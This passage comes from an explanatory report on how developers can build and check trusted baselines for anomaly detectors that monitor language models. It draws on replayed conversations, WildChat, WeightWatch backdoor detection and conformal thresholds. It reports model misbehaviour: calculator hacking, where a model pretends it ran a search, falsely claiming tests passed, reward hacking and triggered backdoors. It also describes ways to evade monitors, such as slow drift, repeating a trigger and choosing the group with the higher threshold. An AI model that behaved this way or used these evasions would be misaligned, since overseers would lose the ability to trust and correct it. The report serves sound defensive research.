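| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate for this behaviour was about 21 times too low, and it was a forecast of a fall when the rate actually tripled. Over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. They were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

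To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The model and its users were the same, so any remaining difference from live traffic had to come from the simulated environment, which caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the replays ran on different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

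The change of users mattered less than the software, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a baseline from an older model's users. But the GPT-5 models are closely related. Users may make quite different requests of a model that is suddenly much more capable, and the researchers caution that their results don't show the method would work in that case.

### From forecasts to a baseline

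Williams and colleagues measured behaviour and didn't fit an anomaly detector, so using replays as a baseline is an inference from their work. It would be a small step in practice, because the new model already computes activations whenever it writes a reply and the developer would only have to store them. A replay is also a test run before release, which makes it a kind of evaluation transcript, so the developer could change where the prompts come from and keep the rest of the arrangement.

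Randomly sampling the conversations to replay would solve one of the problems with measuring coverage. The estimate of unseen kinds, $f_1/n$, would then give the chance that another conversation from the same traffic is of a new kind, which it can't do for hand-picked test questions. Sampling would also give common activities more examples than rare ones. In 200,000 replays, a kind of conversation that makes up one in 10,000 would appear about 20 times, which is roughly what a detector using the 20th nearest neighbour needs.

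Replays also look much less like tests. GPT-5.2 mistook them for evaluations about as often as it did live conversations.

OpenAI points out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays. The chance that it doesn't appear at all is about 90%. A forecaster would then miss it, but a detector that uses the replays as its trusted set could flag it later because the set doesn't contain it.

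Inaccuracies in the simulated environment are a bigger concern for a detector than for a forecast. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 can still be useful, but a detector's distance score adds up tiny shifts across thousands of dimensions. A small difference between the replay software and the live product, such as an outdated system prompt, could therefore cause many false alarms without visibly changing the replies.

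The replays also mix two models' writing, because the new model writes only the last reply and its predecessor wrote the earlier ones. After release, the new model will read its own earlier replies, which could make up most of the text in a long conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns, but activations may be more sensitive than those forecasts to which model wrote the earlier replies.

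### Less examined, but perhaps cleaner

People have examined real conversations less closely than a good evaluation, and some contain misuse that nobody noticed. Recorded misbehaviour is fairly rare, however. The live rates for all 20 behaviours add up to about 1,440 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so at most about 1.4% of replies contained any of them. The most common, fabricated facts, appeared in 0.32% of replies, a little below the 0.5% that was enough to hide misconduct in the earlier example.

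Ordinary chat may therefore be a cleaner baseline than agent evaluations, even without filtering, because Goodfire found so much reward hacking in the evaluations. The developer could also remove the replies that the graders marked.

The 1.4% covers only misbehaviour that the graders recognise in the model's last reply. If a user splits an attack into a series of innocent-looking coding questions, the graders may pass each answer. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour offers some protection. In a retrospective test, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is only one behaviour, and a relatively common one.

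Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can use, which leaves gaps in coverage. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, staff conversations, business accounts, the coding agent Codex, and requests from other companies' software. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. A detector fitted to the remaining conversations could flag a harmless question because the user had attached a document.

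Stored activations need protection too, because they carry information about the conversation. With a Mahalanobis detector, the developer can delete the individual vectors after computing their average and covariance matrix, but a nearest-neighbour detector has to keep them.

### A public substitute

A company releasing its first model has no earlier users, and outside researchers can't see a developer's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers sampled about 100,000 conversations and had newer models rewrite the last reply in each.

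Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate but still informative. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When two models were compared on one kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better model 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat prompts also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the live one, although the conversations were two to three years old.

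Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A detector that used WildChat as its baseline would probably handle short questions well, but a three-hour coding session would look highly anomalous.

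### Why agents are harder to replay

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text, but an agent's next step also depends on files, websites and services, which may have changed since the original session. Rebuilding all of them is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the damage the developer is testing for.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' responses. To make these realistic, they gave it:

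- the original session, so that it could repeat the real response if the new model ran the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the extra material, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

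The result is impressive, but the sessions came from a subset for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. A developer would rarely have that for an outside customer's systems. The original session also becomes less useful once the new model acts differently, which a much more capable model may do early on. The judge compared text, so its verdict doesn't show that the activations matched. Reflection AI did find that labelled probes lost little when trained on simulated tools, which gives some reason for optimism.

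### Synthetic and live baselines in computer security

Computer security researchers faced the same choice in the 1990s. To detect break-ins, they recorded the system calls a program normally makes, which are its requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file. Like activations, system calls show what a program is doing as it runs, and they may reveal a break-in that its visible output doesn't.

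In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues studied sendmail, a program that delivers email. They considered monitoring real mail but worried that it would leave out some legitimate uses, which would then cause false alarms and make the test unfair. Instead, they wrote 112 artificial messages that varied in features such as length, content and destination. When a new message produced an unfamiliar pattern of system calls, they added the pattern to the baseline.

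Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, compared this approach with live recording. They stored every distinct run of ten consecutive system calls. A new run's score was the number of positions in which it differed from the closest stored run. With runs of three calls, for example, "open, write, close" would score 1 if the closest stored run was "open, read, close".

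The synthetic baseline had no false alarms, but only because the researchers had defined everything in it as normal. They acknowledged that they couldn't use it to estimate how many false alarms real use would cause. A developer that measures its detector's false alarm rate on held-out evaluation transcripts has much the same problem.

The live test covered 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at MIT over two weeks. The detector's threshold was just low enough to catch the one known attack on the printing program. With a baseline of 700 randomly chosen jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the baseline to 1,400 jobs roughly halved the rate. With the first 700 jobs as the baseline, as a real system would use, the detector raised only 6 false alarms in the remaining 2,066 jobs. Three of the six came from a missing system file that had probably stopped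 the job from printing, which an administrator would want to know about.

The researchers also recorded the same program at the University of New Mexico. In one comparison, only 141 patterns appeared in both baselines, 29% of MIT's and 40% of New Mexico's. Yet the two baselines detected the attack almost identically. So a baseline from the wrong setting can still catch an attack, even if it would raise many false alarms on ordinary work.

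A baseline is much harder to build for a language model. The team chose system programs because their behaviour is limited and stable, whereas users do many different things and change their habits. At MIT, the baseline grew very little after about 1,000 jobs. There is no reason to expect a chatbot's range of conversations to level off so soon.

Keeping attacks out of the live baseline was also unusually easy, because the known attack needed 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and MIT never had more than 200 in a day. Hofmeyr and colleagues recognised that this check wouldn't rule out an unknown attack. They also warned that a larger baseline includes a greater number of rare patterns, some of which may resemble attacks.

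### Mixing sources

Hofmeyr and colleagues left open how best to combine synthetic and live records, but they saw a use for both. Live recording may miss legitimate features of a program that are rarely used, and synthetic tests can cover them. The same approach would suit a language model, with replays covering ordinary use and evaluations adding rare activities that the developer has examined, such as repairing a security flaw.

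Training Reflection AI's probes on a mixture of synthetic tests and real conversations greatly improved their results on real conversations, which gives some support for including real traffic in the baseline. But the probes' training data was labeled, and an anomaly detector would have no labels to identify any misconduct in the mixture.

The developer should probably set the threshold using the replays alone. Suppose the trusted set has 20,000 replays and 20,000 evaluation runs, and the evaluation runs tend to score higher because they are stranger. A threshold that flags 1% of the whole set flags 400 examples. If all 400 are evaluation runs, it flags no replays, so it is higher than it needs to be for ordinary conversations. A threshold set to flag 1% of held-out replays would be lower and catch more anomalies.

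Mixing in replays does change what an alarm means. Some activity that the developer never examined will look normal because earlier users did it.

### Updating the baseline after release

Any baseline recorded before release will become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but they would affect a detector too. Once the model is live, the developer can add recent conversations to the trusted set and remove old ones.

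A baseline that is updated as the model changes may come to treat bad behaviour as normal. Forrest and colleagues describe earlier security systems that built a profile of each user and adjusted it gradually, so that only abrupt changes raised an alarm. An intruder who changed their behaviour slowly enough could have escaped detection.

A simple model shows how slow is slow enough. Suppose the detector tracks one number and replaces a fraction $\alpha$ of its baseline each day with that day's conversations. If the model's behaviour drifts by $\delta$ standard deviations a day, the gap $g$ between the behaviour and the baseline follows

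$$g_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,g_t + \delta,$$

and settles at $\delta/\alpha$. With 5% replaced each day and a drift of 0.1 standard deviations a day, the gap never exceeds 2. After 100 days the behaviour has moved by 10 standard deviations, but a detector with a threshold of 4 has raised no alarm about it. A frozen copy of the original baseline would have raised one after about 40 days.

Released weights usually stay fixed, so the model itself won't drift like this. But users can learn from one another how to get around its safeguards, and developers often change system prompts and tools. Adding only unflagged conversations to the baseline wouldn't prevent the problem, because each small change looks normal when it happens.

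Keeping the frozen copy takes few resources, and the developer can run both detectors. Conversations that only the frozen detector flags reflect either harmless novelty or a slow change for the worse, and a reviewer can read a sample to find out which. A reviewer should also check each kind of conversation before the developer adds it to the updated baseline, as in the Swahili example.

The response to an alarm also matters. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, by Somayaji and Forrest, describes a later security system that monitors every running program and delays or aborts the system calls of those that behave anomalously. A short delay does little harm to a legitimate user. A developer whose first response to an alarm was equally mild could tolerate more false alarms and would have less reason to rush baseline updates.

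### Reading the weights instead

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the objection that no collection of ordinary examples can show what a hidden behaviour looks like. The weights do contain it, because training put it there. Their method, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. For each of two weight matrices in every layer, it subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits the difference into separate parts:

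$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in the model's activations, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the matrix's output in that direction. WeightWatch keeps the 20 directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ from each matrix, or 40 per layer. When the model runs, WeightWatch measures how closely the activations at each token line up with each direction, and flags a conversation if any value falls outside the normal range.

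The method chooses its directions without example conversations but still needs some to set the normal range for each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations, two-thirds of them from WildChat, and recorded the lowest and highest value for each direction.

The number of examples also limits the false alarm rate. If $n$ conversations, including the new one, come from the same source, the new one has a $1/n$ chance of having the highest value in a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of having the lowest. For $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about

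$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

WeightWatch skips the last three layers, so it monitors 1,160 directions in a 32-layer model. With 50,000 conversations and one range per direction, the limit is 4.6%. The measured rates on backdoored models were below 1%.

Watching a few well-chosen directions avoids the dilution that weakens Mahalanobis distance. If each conversation supplies one value in a given direction and those values follow a bell curve, the values from 50,000 conversations extend about 4.2 standard deviations either side of the average. A shift of six standard deviations in that direction would usually fall outside this range.

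WeightWatch was tested on nine kinds of backdoor, in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. It flagged 93 to 100% of triggered conversations for eight of them. On five models with poisoned reinforcement learning, it caught at least 98.7%. A detector that measured the overall difference between the two models' activations did almost as well on two of the five, but caught only 12%, 20% and 52% on the others.

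For the ninth backdoor, the figure was 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan blame contamination, because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the 50,000 conversations. When they trained a similar model with unusual trigger words, the share flagged before the reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 70%. Contamination probably explains some of the misses, but apparently not most.

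WeightWatch also flagged questions about topics that three models had been trained to forget. It caught 91% and 95% of these on two models but 36% on the third.

The researchers ran the detectors for the backdoored models on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and at most 0.39% of its questions caused false alarms. This less prominent result may matter most for the choice of baseline, because it shows that a baseline of mostly real conversations covered exam questions well. Chen and colleagues went roughly the other way, from a baseline of tests to unfamiliar harmless material, and had far more false alarms. The detectors were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that everyday chat includes exam-style questions more often than exams include everyday chat.

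WeightWatch examines only what fine-tuning changed, so it can't detect a behaviour the base model already had. It would miss a model that misuses an ability from its original training, unless fine-tuning had altered how the model uses that ability. It also needs the base model's weights, which outsiders often lack, though a developer would have its own. The researchers also tried analysing the final weights alone, and the results ranged from perfect detection to nearly random.

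The method may also struggle to find a small change among many large ones. The models that the researchers fully fine-tuned themselves were trained on only 1,252 examples, half of which contained the trigger, so the backdoor was a large part of what they learned. A commercial model's later training covers thousands of skills, and a rare bad behavior might not appear among the top 20 directions. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined OLMo, an open model with public training data, political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, yet none of the directions they labelled was about politics.

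As a live monitor, WeightWatch has an extreme form of the updating problem, because each time it flags a conversation, it widens the normal range to include the new value. The reported detection rates are for the first use of a trigger, and an attacker who repeated the trigger might go undetected the second time. Freezing the range would prevent this, but every harmless conversation outside it would then keep raising alarms until a reviewer approved it.

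## How could a developer check a baseline before relying on it?

No established protocol exists for checking a trusted set made of evaluation transcripts. The sequence below is a synthesis of methods that researchers have used on related problems, mostly with labelled classifiers and general outlier detectors:

1. Leave out one whole evaluation at a time and count how much of it the detector flags.
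2. Score ordinary conversations that people have reviewed.
3. Score pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they look like a test.
4. Plant known anomalies and count how many the detector catches.

Only the planted anomalies test whether the detector catches anything. The other checks test for false alarms. The developer has to set a threshold first because all the checks need one.

### Setting the threshold

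An anomaly score of 64.3 means little on its own. A conformal p-value replaces it with a rank. The developer sets aside $n$ trusted transcripts that play no part in fitting the detector, scores them, and compares each new conversation with them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out trusted scores at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If four of 999 held-out transcripts score at least as high as a conversation, that conversation gets a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. The method works with any detector, and if the developer flags every conversation with a p-value of $\alpha$ or less, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ on average (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package that does the calculation.

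With $n$ held-out trusted examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a target false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 examples. With exactly 9,999, the detector flags only conversations that score higher than all of them, so one odd transcript can set the threshold. Bates and colleagues warn that the guaranteed rate is an average over all the held-out sets a developer might have drawn, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. With 9,999 examples, the true false alarm rate has a 37% chance of being above 1 in 10,000 and a 5% chance of being above 3 in 10,000. With 99,999 examples, the tenth-highest score sets the threshold, and the true rate is typically within about a third of the target.

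The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that a normal new conversation must be like another draw from the pool that supplied the held-out transcripts. Its score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to last among theirs, so it lands in the top 1% only 1% of the time.

A coverage gap breaks this condition. If the trusted set is all in English and the detector scores every Swahili conversation above every English one, even a harmless Swahili conversation gets the lowest possible p-value. That is 1/1,000 with 999 held-out transcripts and 1/10,000 with 9,999, so adding more English transcripts makes the conversation look more anomalous.

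*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) shows that the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. Here $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the held-out examples and normal traffic, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If 5% of normal traffic is of kinds that no evaluation contains, $\varepsilon$ is at least 5%, so even with a target of 1 in 10,000 the guaranteed limit is at least 5.01%.

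In one set of experiments, a phishing classifier calibrated to a 1% false-positive target on legitimate email from one public collection flagged 2.1% of legitimate email from another. When Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring, the rate stayed below 1% whichever collection was used for calibration, so a change of source doesn't always matter. It probably matters more for an anomaly detector, which learns without labels.

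*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that giving recent examples more weight keeps the error small if the data drift slowly, but weighting can't help with a kind of conversation that has no examples.

With any version of the method, a developer should keep all repeated runs of one question in the same set, either fitting or held-out. Splitting them would put near-copies of the fitting data in the held-out set and make the held-out scores too low. The developer should also recalibrate after any change to the model or its prompts, as Bista and colleagues advise.

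### Leaving out one evaluation at a time

This check needs only the stored activations. For each evaluation in turn, the developer removes it, fits the detector and sets the threshold on the rest, and counts how many of the removed transcripts the detector flags. That count matters more to the operator than the number of features, which is what a coverage curve measures.

If the target flag rate is 1% and the detector flags about 1% of a removed evaluation, the other evaluations already cover that kind of work. If it flags 60%, it treats unfamiliar but harmless work as anomalous, and users will certainly bring kinds of work that no evaluation includes. High rates on many evaluations are evidence against relying on the baseline, although nobody has established a cutoff. The count should exclude transcripts with known misconduct, since the detector ought to flag those.

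In the closest published test, *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 labelled datasets to train and test classifiers that tell malicious prompts from harmless ones by the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test data both included prompts from every dataset, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. The false alarm rate on held-out harmless datasets ranged from 0.4% for Dolly, a set of general instructions, to 17.4% for emails from the energy company Enron.

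That range is a reason to report every evaluation separately, since an average would hide the detector's trouble with email. Fomin also cautions that the method understates the problem when datasets resemble one another. If a suite has three similar coding tests, removing one still leaves two like it, so the developer should also try removing whole families of tests.

Leaving out one evaluation at a time can't reveal a problem that all the evaluations share. If every test has an exam-like layout or a short system prompt, that feature stays in the trusted set no matter which test the developer removes. A baseline could therefore pass this check and still trigger alarms on most real conversations.

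### Scoring ordinary conversations

A developer can check a baseline directly by scoring conversations that weren't written as tests. Before release, these could be replays of an earlier model's conversations. If these conversations are normal and exchangeable with the held-out transcripts, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% below 0.1 and about 1% below 0.01. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) recommends checking for this even spread in particle physics.

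A pile-up of p-values near zero indicates a coverage gap. Having too few small p-values is also a bad sign because it means the threshold is higher than everyday use requires, and this problem is easier to overlook.

Results can be evenly spread overall but uneven within particular groups, so the developer should break them down by language, length, subject and type of customer. One of the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* flagged 1.0% of short harmless prompts, but 13.6% of very long ones and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which were deliberately written to resemble attacks.

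How people choose the conversations can bias the result. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed-normal examples come from cases that someone cleared, so they are not a random sample. If reviewers discard every conversation they can't decide about, the remainder will look more normal than real traffic. The developer should draw the sample before the review starts and report the undecided cases separately.

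Even if a test produces no false alarms, the true rate may be above zero. If that rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent normal conversations is $(1-r)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so a test with no false alarms gives an upper limit of about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

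To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 conversations without a false alarm. Only 3,000 conversations without one would still allow a rate of 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily conversations. The detector's true false alarm rate also has to be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the detector would pass the 300,000-conversation test only 5% of the time. At 1 in a million, it would pass 74% of the time.

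When real anomalies are rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can make most positive results false. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a test with no false positives in 13,000 uses, for something that occurs once in 250,000 cases. Every positive result is real if the true false-positive rate is zero, but only 4.9% are if it is 1 in 13,000. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, in which case only 1.7% would be real.

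To count false alarms, reviewers need to read only the conversations that the detector flags, not all 300,000. But the conversations must be independent, so thousands from one customer with one system prompt don't count as thousands of trials. The rule also applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If 1,500 of the 300,000 conversations are in Swahili, finding no false alarms among them bounds the false alarm rate for Swahili only at 1 in 500.

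A detector that never flags anything would pass perfectly, so a good result here says nothing about detection.

### Comparing matched pairs

If ordinary conversations cause too many alarms, the developer needs to know whether the cause is their subject matter or that they don't look like tests. The developer can check by writing the same harmless tasks both as tests and as ordinary requests and comparing the detector's scores, provided that the two versions of each task differ only in that presentation.

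The informative pairs are those in which the detector flags only one version. Suppose that, out of 2,000 pairs, it flags only the ordinary version in 60 and only the test version in 20. If form made no difference, these 80 pairs would split about evenly, with 31 to 49 on each side in most experiments. A 60–20 split would therefore count against the baseline.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) shows how to produce such pairs and how hard it is. The researchers started with 371 roleplay prompts designed to test honesty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt seven times to make it more natural, and a probe for evaluation awareness picked the version that looked most like real use. The researchers then checked all 371 selected versions by hand for changes of meaning. They also altered sentences at random in a control set to test whether any rewriting at all would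 change the probe's scores.

The share of prompts that the probe classified as real use rose from 14.8% to 26.4% after rewriting, compared with 15.1% after random changes. The probe therefore still classified most of the rewritten prompts as tests. If a detector gave the original and rewritten prompts similar scores, the most likely explanation might be that the rewriting had failed to make the prompts resemble real use.

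Meaning can also change despite a manual check. In one example from Xiong and colleagues, the original prompt has the model play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague. In the new version, a user asks the model for advice on spreading such rumours. Those are different tasks, so a difference in activations would not be surprising.

Devbunova found that a language model rewriting users' requests as exam questions had also filled in some of the answers, a less visible problem. The probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. A developer should check for similar traces of the rewriting and have the same model reword the test versions too, so that both versions in each pair share its style.

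Changing the layout may not be enough for larger models. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models of up to about 14 billion parameters to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% of those given by the largest models. Most of the largest models' other reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose. Stated reasons may not match what happens inside a model, but newly written tasks would at least rule out memory of a famous benchmark.

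Rewriting only the system prompt is unlikely to be enough either. When Nayan and colleagues tried this on 35 models, the AUROC for recognising tests fell by at most 0.10.

### Planting anomalies

The developer also has to find out what the detector misses. It can test the detector on cases of misconduct that reviewers removed from the trusted set. These are the most natural examples because the released model, or a close relative, produced them unprompted. The developer can add to these by training a hidden behaviour into a copy of the model. The extra training shifts the model's activations, so the developer would then have to record the copy's activations on the whole trusted set and fit a new detector.

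Every planted anomaly needs a normal counterpart with the same subject, difficulty and length. Otherwise the detector may score well just by flagging an unusual topic. Mallen and colleagues matched difficulty this way when they tested the quirky models.

Some of the planted anomalies should resemble material in the trusted set, because a detector that catches only bizarre behaviour would miss them. If the set includes network scans from security tests, the developer could plant a coding session in which the agent scans a network without permission. The developer could also plant an otherwise ordinary session in which the agent claims that tests passed when it never ran them.

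A developer who plants only one easy example can greatly overestimate a detector. In the backdoor tests by Keenan and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance did well on the fixed tag but little better than guessing on the biography. On a third model, trained to make its triggered activations resemble its normal ones, the detector's AUROC was only 0.66. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that was effective across all their models and tasks.

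The developer should report the share of planted anomalies that the detector catches at the threshold it will use. In simulations in *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026), detectors with the same AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they caught.

If the detector misses many planted anomalies that resemble trusted material, that is strong evidence against the baseline. Catching most of them is weaker evidence in its favour, because the test covers only the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to plant. The rule of three applies to misses as well as false alarms, so a detector that catches all 30 examples of one kind could still be missing up to about 10% of that kind.

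The developer can use the same examples to test how much contamination the baseline tolerates. It can add planted transcripts to a copy of the trusted set a few at a time, refitting the detector after each addition, until the detector stops flagging the ones left out. If five are enough to cause this, reviewers need to clean the real set very thoroughly.

### From error rates to alarms

A small coverage gap can produce most of the alarms. Consider a service with a million normal conversations a day, 95% of them of kinds that the evaluations cover:

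| Traffic | Conversations a day | False alarm rate | False alarms a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered | 950,000 | 0.1% | 950 |
| Not covered | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 10,950 |

The detector flags about 1.1% of all traffic, and 91% of the alarms come from the gap. If it also caught ten real anomalies a day, reviewers would have to read about 1,100 conversations to find each one.

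Raising the threshold until the alarms from the gap stop also hides real anomalies in the covered traffic, because the detector applies the same threshold to both. For example, if scores for covered conversations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a false alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.1. If the detector flags 20% of conversations in the gap, and their scores have the same spread, those scores must centre on about 2.25. Cutting that 20% to 0.1% requires raising the threshold to 5.3.

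Misconduct in covered traffic might centre on 4.5, with the same spread. The detector would catch 92% of it at the old threshold but only 20% at the new one. The change would eliminate nearly all the false alarms, but the detector would lose most of its value on the traffic it had handled well.

Bista and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off with GPT-4o as a phishing detector. A stricter threshold lowered false alarms from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the share of malicious and unwanted email that it caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. The drop was so large partly because GPT-4o produced only ten different scores, which left few thresholds to choose from.

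How much detection to give up for fewer false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When Google DeepMind chose a threshold for its Gemini probes, it weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare compared with ordinary use.

A separate threshold for each group avoids much of the trade-off. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) applies this approach, called Mondrian conformal prediction, to sprays of particles in a physics detector. It ranks each spray only against others of similar energy, which limits the false alarm rate in every energy range. In the example above, thresholds of 3.1 for covered traffic and 5.3 for the gap would give 1,000 false alarms a day, and the detector would still catch 92% of the misconduct in covered traffic.

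The developer would need at least 999 normal examples from the gap to set a 0.1% threshold there, and a way to assign each conversation to a group before scoring it. Misconduct in the gap would still have to stand out more than misconduct elsewhere to trigger an alarm, so a user who knew about the groups could switch to the group with the higher threshold.

Once the developer has those examples, it could add some to the trusted set, as in the Swahili case, and keep the rest for calibration. It should then plant the same anomalies again and compare the share the detector catches with the share it caught before the change.
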